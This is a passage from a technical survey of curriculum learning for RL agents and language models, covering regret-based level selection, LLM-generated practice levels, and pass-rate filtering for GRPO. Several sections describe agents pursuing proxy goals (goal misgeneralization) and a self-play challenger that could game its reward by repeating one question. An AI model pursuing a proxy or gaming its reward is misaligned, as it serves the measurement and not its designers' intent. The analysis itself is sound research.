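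*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives. The first is the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, which domain randomisation maximises. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal conflicts with a proxy goal in a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each conflicting level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best. For example, if the intended goal is to reach the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 mazes, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may therefore stop at this policy. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, not which policy a network will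 learn.

The second objective is to minimize worst-case regret. If the student can see the whole level, one policy can in principle be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. Its return is within ε of the best possible wherever the cheese appears. The corner-seeking policy has a regret close to 1 in some mazes, so it is not within ε of the minimum when ε is small.

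This guarantee assumes that the teacher can find and train on the conflicting levels and that the reward is correct on them. If a designer never considered mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the reward might be wrong in those mazes. The guarantee also weakens when the student cannot see the whole level, because the bound then grows by the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst mixture of levels and that of the levels in use. A student stuck at a regret of 1 on T-mazes has no incentive to reduce a regret of 0.9 in a maze where it runs to the wrong corner.

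The experiments used three kinds of maze. The proxy was the corner in one and a dish that usually held the cheese in another. In the third, the mouse spent keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Domain randomisation produced students that pursued the proxy unless conflicting levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key mazes, or 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, robust PLR and ACCEL prevented this behaviour with only 1 per cent conflicting levels. The most reliable combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated by solving each maze with a separate program. This combination was highly robust in all three environments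 even when only one training level in 100,000 was conflicting. Once such a level entered the buffer, its high regret kept it there and ACCEL made edited copies of it.

One reason the practical methods fell short is that they may never find a conflicting level. Robust PLR can only replay levels the generator has produced, and the main version of ACCEL used edits that never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish. When the edits could move it away, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original generator never produced a conflicting level.

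The other reason is that the teacher's estimate of regret was biased. Without the solver, the teacher estimated regret as the student's best return on a level minus its current average. In key mazes with only three chests, a student rarely does well by chance, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation because its edits produced more of the levels that the biased estimates had favoured.

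A better signal would help a lot here, but it has to be close to true regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, p(1−p), where p is the success rate. If a mouse runs to the corner and never finds cheese placed elsewhere, both p and learnability are 0 on those levels, so a teacher using this score would skip them, as it skips the unsolved maze. Occasional accidental successes could bring them back into the curriculum.

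### Levels that repeat the same lesson

Two mazes can both have high regret and differ only in a wall that the student never approaches. Practice on one then makes practice on the other largely redundant. Up-to-date scores would show that both had become easy, but replay methods rescore a level only when the student plays it again. Even perfect scores would not favor a buffer of varied challenges over one with many versions of the same challenge.

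*Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) introduces DIPLR, which adds a term for variety to robust PLR. DIPLR compares levels by what the student does in them, because the same settings can produce different layouts, such as quite different terrain in the two-legged walker's environment. For each level, it records how often the student visits each state and takes each action there. The distance between two levels is the Wasserstein distance between these records, which is the smallest average distance the visits in one level would have to move to match those in the other. If the student splits its time equally between cells 2 and 4 of a corridor in one level, and spends all its time in cell 4 in another, half the visits have to move two cells, so the distance is 1.

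A new level's diversity score is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer. The teacher ranks levels by this score and by estimated regret, and mixes the two resulting probabilities as PLR mixes score and staleness. The researchers report that, on three benchmarks, diversity alone worked better than estimated regret alone and the combination worked best. Diversity may have beaten regret partly because their regret estimate, positive value loss, is weak. Measuring diversity also takes extra computation, because in the published algorithm the student replays every stored level after each round to refresh the distances. *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) combines a similar measure of diversity with a level generator trained through self-play.

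DIPLR compares a level with the others in the buffer. CENIE, the method in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), compares it with the student's experience on all earlier levels. A level is novel if it produces combinations of states and actions that the student has rarely encountered, and the teacher uses this novelty alongside regret. Using novelty alone would be risky, because an impossible maze with an unfamiliar dead end can also be novel.

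Adding more types of environment can also lower performance when the total amount of computation is fixed. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that receive images as well as text on a pool of 200 environments. Models trained on one environment each averaged 48.4, while a single model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2. When the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions of the same tasks, the two averages were much closer, at 70.4 and 69.5.

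They then selected environments by the abilities each one requires. GPT-5 divided recorded attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position", and the researchers compiled 72 core abilities from these steps. Their procedure repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most new abilities, with penalties for similarity to those already chosen and for training gradients that point in opposing directions. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on these worked better than training on all 200.

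### Tasks worth learning

A varied set of levels at the right difficulty can still be useless. A teacher could ask the student to touch one wall tile while facing north, then another while facing south, and so on forever. Each task might be new and partly learned, and no score based on the student's results would show that these skills aren't useful for anything else. The teacher needs another way to judge what is worth learning.

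One option is to have a language model choose tasks. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, OMNI, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, selects tasks using a model of what people find interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, writes environments as separate challenges and does not arrange them so that each prepares the student for the next. The tasks a language model selects as interesting may also have little to do with what a particular student needs.

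*Dreaming in Code* instead takes its purpose from a fixed target, the survival game Craftax, in which players gather resources, make tools and descend through dangerous floors. The language model writes practice versions of the game as Python programs. It can place creatures and materials, give the student equipment, change the rules of combat and set a goal. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The teacher picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and that has no variants yet, or only variants the student solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours high learnability.
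2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model turns the description into code, and a short trial run filters out programs that crash.
4. The student trains on new and stored levels, with 20 per cent of all practice in the real game.

Craftax gives easy rewards for things like eating and collecting wood. As in the problem of proxy goals, a student could pursue these rewards and ignore the goal of the practice level. The language model would then wrongly classify the neglected goal as too hard. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's average return in the real game.

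The table shows the average return on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds after 2 billion steps. The full method and ordinary training had eight runs each, and the altered versions had five.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a 235-billion-parameter language model | 48.6 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.9 |
| 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.4 |
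| Language model sets the goal but cannot change the world | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training, no curriculum | 41.6 |
| No information about the parent level or the student | 41.1 |

Ordinary training also did best among the comparison methods, so PLR, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomisation did not improve on it in this game. Those methods could choose only among random terrain layouts, which do not change the order of skills in the game. The comparison therefore shows the value of a richer source of levels more than any flaw in the methods' scores.

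Most of the gain came from letting the model rebuild the world around the student's current abilities. Choosing parents by learnability added only about 2 points to the average return, but it mattered more for the hardest skills. With the full method, the student defeated one kind of underground enemy in 15 per cent of episodes and another in 11 per cent. With random parents, it did so in only 0.6 and 0.1 per cent, and none of the comparison methods defeated either enemy. The full method's student also made iron armour in 47 per cent of episodes, against 15 per cent for the best comparison method, which helps to explain why it survived long enough to meet those enemies.

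The experiment in the last row of the table removes both the parent level and the student's results, so it does not show whether the model needed one or both. The levels are also limited to what the game engine can run. Because the teacher still uses p(1−p), it can still favor levels decided by luck. The researchers suggest correcting this with a measure of learning progress.

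## Language models: choosing and generating problems of intermediate difficulty

In *Dreaming in Code*, a language model wrote the levels, but a language model can also be the student. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. The reward typically comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers often call the success rate p the pass rate.

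### Learning from a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method behind most of the work below, has no critic. The model answers each question G times, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0, and the model has written eight answers without learning anything from the reward.

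A group is therefore useful only if it contains both outcomes, which happens with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The same formula gave the chance that a goal looks intermediate after a few attempts.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |

With eight answers per problem, a problem with a pass rate from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a useful group at least 94 per cent of the time. Selecting useful groups therefore works more like Goal GAN's window than like a score with a sharp peak at 0.5.

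### Discarding groups without a signal

*DAPO* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance and its university partners, describes how this problem grows during training. As the model improved, it answered more and more questions correctly on every attempt, so each batch contained fewer useful groups. The remedy, dynamic sampling, generates 16 answers to each question, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of 512 useful groups.

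The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for school students. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. Several other changes raised this to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. The team averaged each score over 32 rounds of testing, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs. The 8-point gain also depends on the order in which the team added the changes.

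Dynamic sampling generates answers that it then discards. According to *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the compute it needs grows with 1/p_keep, where p_keep is the share of groups that are useful. If that share is 30 per cent, the model has to answer about four batches of questions to fill one. The ByteDance team argues that this need not slow training much, because a batch already has to wait for its longest answers. But *Manifold Bandits* (2026) later found that dynamic sampling took much more time than the other methods compared, though it produced more useful groups. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), it did worse when every method was limited to the same number of generated tokens.

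Dynamic sampling also discards most attempts at hard questions. With eight answers per question and a pass rate of 0.05, about two thirds of the groups contain no correct answer and are discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards a narrow band of medium questions, and proposes adapting the number of answers to the question. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct answers to hard questions.

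A simpler practice is to filter the questions once, before training. For its mathematics experiments, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) had a model answer each question eight times and removed those it got right at least six times, which left about 15,000. Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A question with a true pass rate of 60 per cent has a 32 per cent chance of receiving at least six correct answers and being excluded from the whole run.

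### Choosing questions by learnability

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies p(1−p) to language models, much as Sampling for Learnability applies it to levels. At each training step, the teacher draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and keeps those with the highest learnability. The tests used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K combines several sources. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates values from extra attempts.

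| Training method and questions | Accuracy without LILO | Accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares the number of steps needed to match the best accuracy of ordinary training, but LILO's steps take longer. With PPO, LILO spent 80 seconds per step generating answers, compared with 20 for ordinary training, and both spent 200 seconds on updates. Each step therefore took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the 2.5-fold reduction in steps on MATH becomes about a twofold reduction in time. The time advantage could disappear for a model that writes very long answers, because generation would then take up most of each step.

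Foster and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the squared size of the policy gradient is at most p(1−p) times a factor that depends on the policy. They point out that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes p(1−p) from this upper bound. But the bound gives little information about the actual improvement, which still peaked at p = 0.5 after the same division in the earlier logistic example.

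### Predicting pass rates

A teacher can avoid the extra answers by predicting which questions will be useful. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* keeps a probability distribution over each question's pass rate and updates it whenever the model answers that question. If the teacher starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the model then answers correctly two times out of eight, the estimated pass rate becomes (1 + 2)/(2 + 8), or 0.3. To choose a batch, the teacher draws a random value from each question's distribution and takes the questions with values closest to the target. Questions with few results have wide distributions, so the teacher tries them from time to time. *ThinkPrior* (2026) replaces the identical starting values with estimates of each question's difficulty, made before the model has answered anything.

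Such predictions seem to recover much of the benefit of dynamic sampling. In *Manifold Bandits*, curriculum-based samplers produced roughly 40 per cent more useful groups than uniform sampling in nearly the same training time. However, *Manifold Bandits* measured the speed of learning by accuracy on the training questions.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports a more demanding test. At each step, a critic predicted the pass rates of 24 questions, and the model answered the eight with predictions closest to 0.5. This helped two of the six models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both improved again in new runs. The other four gained nothing, so selecting for a pass rate near one half does not guarantee improvement. Choosing eight of the 24 at random gave the same results as ordinary GRPO, so the two models' gains came from the choice of questions. A filter that used only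 the official difficulty ratings in MATH brought no benefit, as one would expect if difficulty depends on the student.

### When the hardest questions work best

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to contradict the preference for intermediate difficulty. They had each model answer the GSM8K training questions five times, selected 10 per cent of the questions by pass rate, and trained the model on those with GRPO. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

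| Model | Easiest 10% | Medium 10% | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

As Qwen3-4B improved during training, it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to the initially hardest questions in 34 per cent of steps, compared with 4 per cent for the initially easiest. Across all models and selections of questions, this share correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy. The hardest questions worked best because they stayed at intermediate difficulty for longest. A team that chooses its questions only once should therefore aim for an initial pass rate below 0.5.

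Two details of the design also favour the hard selection. A question with a pass rate of 0.2 produces five wrong answers a third of the time, so a question that the model failed five times may still be within its reach. The "medium" questions are those close to the median of the pool, and these can be easy if the model already solves most of the pool. Pikus and colleagues report that only the hard selection improved Qwen3-4B's result on AIME 2025, but the improvement was from five to six of the test's 15 questions.

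### Studies in which order made no difference

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared training in order of difficulty with training in random order, using the same number of updates. The questions were synthetic arithmetic problems and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, so their difficulty could be set exactly. Neither order had a consistent advantage when the models were tested on harder problems than any in training. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3 per cent before training, 27 per cent after GRPO in random order and 28 per cent after GRPO in order of difficulty.

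These schedules were fixed in advance, regardless of the model's pass rates. The models could also solve some of the training problems from the start. Llama-3.2-1B solved 95 per cent of the one-step problems and 39 per cent of the five-step ones, the hardest of that type in training. Random order therefore gave it useful groups throughout, much as levels of mixed difficulty did for the walking robots. The study is good evidence against the idea that easy problems must come first, but it does not test a teacher that selects problems by pass rate. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) likewise found that the better order, easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy, depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty.

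The order of tasks can matter more when the model cannot solve the hardest ones at first. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to look a given number of steps ahead without writing out its reasoning. For tasks of up to 128 steps, lengthening them in stages reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.25 to 2.27. At 256 steps, the model trained in stages reached 98 per cent accuracy, while the one trained without stages levelled off at about 45 per cent. This resembles the corridor of left and right turns. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) shows theoretically that choosing questions adaptively can reduce the computation needed to learn from a checker.

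### Generators with adjustable difficulty

A fixed pool eventually runs out of useful questions, however well the teacher chooses. *REASONING GYM* (2025) avoids this with programs that generate reasoning tasks of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on a word task, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever performance exceeded 70 per cent over 20 steps. The model learned faster and ended with a higher reward than one trained on words of all lengths from the start.

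A curriculum can vary more than the size of its tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents often failed because they misread images. Adding a text description of the important objects raised the average score from 13.5 to 31.7 on single-turn tasks and from 10.7 to 20.9 on tasks with several turns. Their curriculum therefore starts with all such aids and removes them in five stages. Within each stage, it gradually enlarges the tasks, for example by using bigger grids. Some practice always comes from earlier stages to limit forgetting. They report that this curriculum was more stable and more effective than enlarging the tasks alone.

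When a generator has many settings, it may not be obvious which combinations are hard. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, treat each combination as a level and search for useful levels much as ACCEL does:

1. The teacher fills a buffer with levels from all parts of the range.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret and those it has not used recently.
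3. It replaces some of these with random levels and changes one setting in some of the others. It makes such changes most often to levels with an average pass rate between 5 and 95 per cent.
4. The generator writes new questions for each level, and the model answers each question several times.
5. The model learns from the answers by GRPO, and the teacher uses the same answers to update its regret estimates.

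For a question that the model answers correctly s times out of n, the regret estimate is 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. One success in eight therefore gives 0.875, and seven give 0.125. The expected value is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p

which is also PAIRED's estimate when the antagonist is only as good as the protagonist. With eight answers, it is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26, so it favours harder questions than p(1−p) does. The teacher averages the estimate over a level's questions, so a level that mixes mastered and impossible questions scores 0 and does not pass for a half-learned one.

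The longest comparison used DICE, a task in which the model calculates exact probabilities for rolls of several dice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on unseen levels, averaged over four runs. Most methods trained for 500 steps, and DAPO had the same total number of answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | 25.4% |
| Fixed levels, equally likely | 31.9% |
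| Fixed levels, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Regret and random new levels, no edits | 33.5% |
| Edits, but levels equally likely | 47.1% |
| Regret and edits, no random new levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Choosing levels by regret from a fixed set was no better than choosing at random. Most of the gain came from editing levels, as with ACCEL. Regret seems to make the edits more effective, but the comparison between 47.1 and 62.5 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two versions also differ in how often they edit easy and hard levels. Faro and colleagues describe the edits as a way to go beyond the difficulty range of the starting levels, so the methods with fixed levels may have lacked suitable practice levels for the hardest tests, where the full method scored 20.7 per cent and the standard alternatives scored less than 5.5 per cent.

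After 500 steps on a task about finding the largest island in a grid, the full method scored 73.7 per cent and the best alternative scored 52.0. The advantage was smaller on three tasks run for only 200 steps. On Countdown, for example, the scores were 50.9 and 44.7 per cent. On decimal arithmetic, the gap was about as large as the variation between runs.

### Resuming from half-finished solutions

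A teacher can also choose where in a solution to start, as reverse curriculum generation did for robots. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, attach a second network to a language model. The language model reads a Sudoku or a maze, and the second network revises a complete draft of the solution again and again. Their method, FOCUS, saves the drafts along the way and measures how much the error falls over the next h revisions of each one:

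D = log(E_after / (ρ^h · E_before))

Here E is the error and ρ^h is the target, the fraction of the error that should remain. Suppose the target is one half and a draft has an error of 40. If the error falls to 20, D is 0. If it falls only to 36, D is 0.59 and the draft is too hard. If it falls to 4, D is −1.6 and the draft is too easy. Training resumes from the draft with D closest to 0. The method measures progress within one attempt instead of a success rate, and it learns from the correct solutions instead of a reward.

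With Qwen3-1.7B, FOCUS solved 64.4 per cent of very hard Sudokus, compared with 7.2 per cent when the researchers trained the second network only on final answers. On mazes, the figures were 91.1 and 86.0 per cent. Four larger models showed similar patterns. But FOCUS also penalises slow progress and learns partly from another trained solver, so these gains do not isolate the effect of choosing drafts. Each result also comes from a single run.

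The researchers then removed the second network and tested whether the language model had become better at mathematics and at predicting what code does. After Sudoku training, the average score on four tests rose for two of the five models and fell for three. After maze training, it rose for four, but by at most 0.6 points. These results are weak evidence that the training improved reasoning in general.

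### Can a curriculum extend what a model can solve?

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more consistent without solving new problems.

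Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim that a curriculum can do more. They repeat the following round three times:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers group the problems by how long the first success takes.
2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solves. The student learns to imitate them.
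3. The student trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes both hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Pass@256, averaged over five models and three tests, rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had not solved in 256 attempts. They also failed on 38 that the original models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

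The comparison does not isolate the effect of the curriculum, because ordinary training had no solutions from a teacher model. There were only sixty worked solutions, but they covered exactly the problems on which a model learns nothing from reward alone. The results also differ by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests, at both one and 256 attempts.

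The scores before training are surprisingly low, too. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, at the first attempt, and 12 per cent of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues measured 91 per cent on MATH and 27 per cent on AIME 2025 for a model of the same name, with a single attempt at each problem. Different prompts, limits on answer length or versions of the model could explain the gap. The original model might have solved some of the problems that became "solvable" if it had been tested under other conditions.

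Pass@k can also rise without a curriculum. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the models first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

### Models that write their own problems

A generator like the one for DICE needs a programmer who can write down the rules of the task. Since 2025, several systems have instead used a language model to write the problems, usually rewarding it for problems that it or a second copy of it solves only some of the time. This resembles asymmetric self-play, except that the model that writes a problem may not know a solution.

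In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), one model writes short Python programs and then solves problems about them. It predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructs the program from examples. Running the program supplies the correct answer. If the model's average success on a problem is r, its reward for proposing that problem is 1 − r when r is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Frontier Learning uses the same formula to estimate regret for a single question.

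R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published in the same year, does without a program that knows the answer. A challenger writes mathematics questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share m of the answers agree with that label, the challenger's main reward is

1 − 2|m − 1/2|

which is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions with a middling m. The table shows what this reward does with different kinds of hypothetical question.

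| Question | Solver's answers | m | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | All correct | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Half-learned | Half correct, the rest all different | 0.5 | 1 | Correct |
| Ambiguous | Half for each of two readings | 0.5 | 1 | Arbitrary |
| Common mistake | 60% the same wrong answer, 40% correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | Wrong |
| Hopeless | Ten different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | Arbitrary |

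The ambiguous question has the same problem as the coin-flip maze, and it receives the maximum reward. The common mistake is more harmful because, with nine answers, the wrong one wins the vote 73 per cent of the time, and the update then makes the mistake more frequent. Once the solver always gives the wrong answer, m is 1 and the question looks mastered.

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels against a stronger model and found that their accuracy fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. By then, training rewarded a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. The solver's mathematics scores still rose over these rounds, so training can still work for a while with many bad labels, but such a decline limits how long a system can usefully run without outside checks.

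The challenger could also earn the full reward by writing the same good question over and over. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw this narrowness in Alice. R-Zero subtracts a penalty for questions whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch, but such a penalty cannot detect the same idea in different words.

Checking answers by running code removes the errors that come from voting, as long as each program always gives the same output. Absolute Zero tests this by running each proposed program twice, though a program with two equally likely outputs would still pass half the time. Running code also restricts the problems to those a program can express. COvolve's handwritten maze checks serve a similar purpose.

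In SPICE, which Liu and colleagues described in 2025, the challenger reads a passage from a document and writes a question with an answer based on it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The challenger's reward is again highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues report average gains over the original models of roughly 9 points in mathematics and 10 in general reasoning. These gains therefore include the effect of reinforcement learning itself as well as that of the documents.

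Generating questions from documents makes the labels more likely to be correct, but a question can still be unclear without its passage. A teacher could test this by having the solver also answer with the passage in view. If the answers are still split, the question is probably ambiguous. If they become correct, the question has a clear answer, but that answer may be trivia, such as the attendance at a particular meeting. The solver could only guess such a fact without the passage, and learning it would not help the solver answer other questions.
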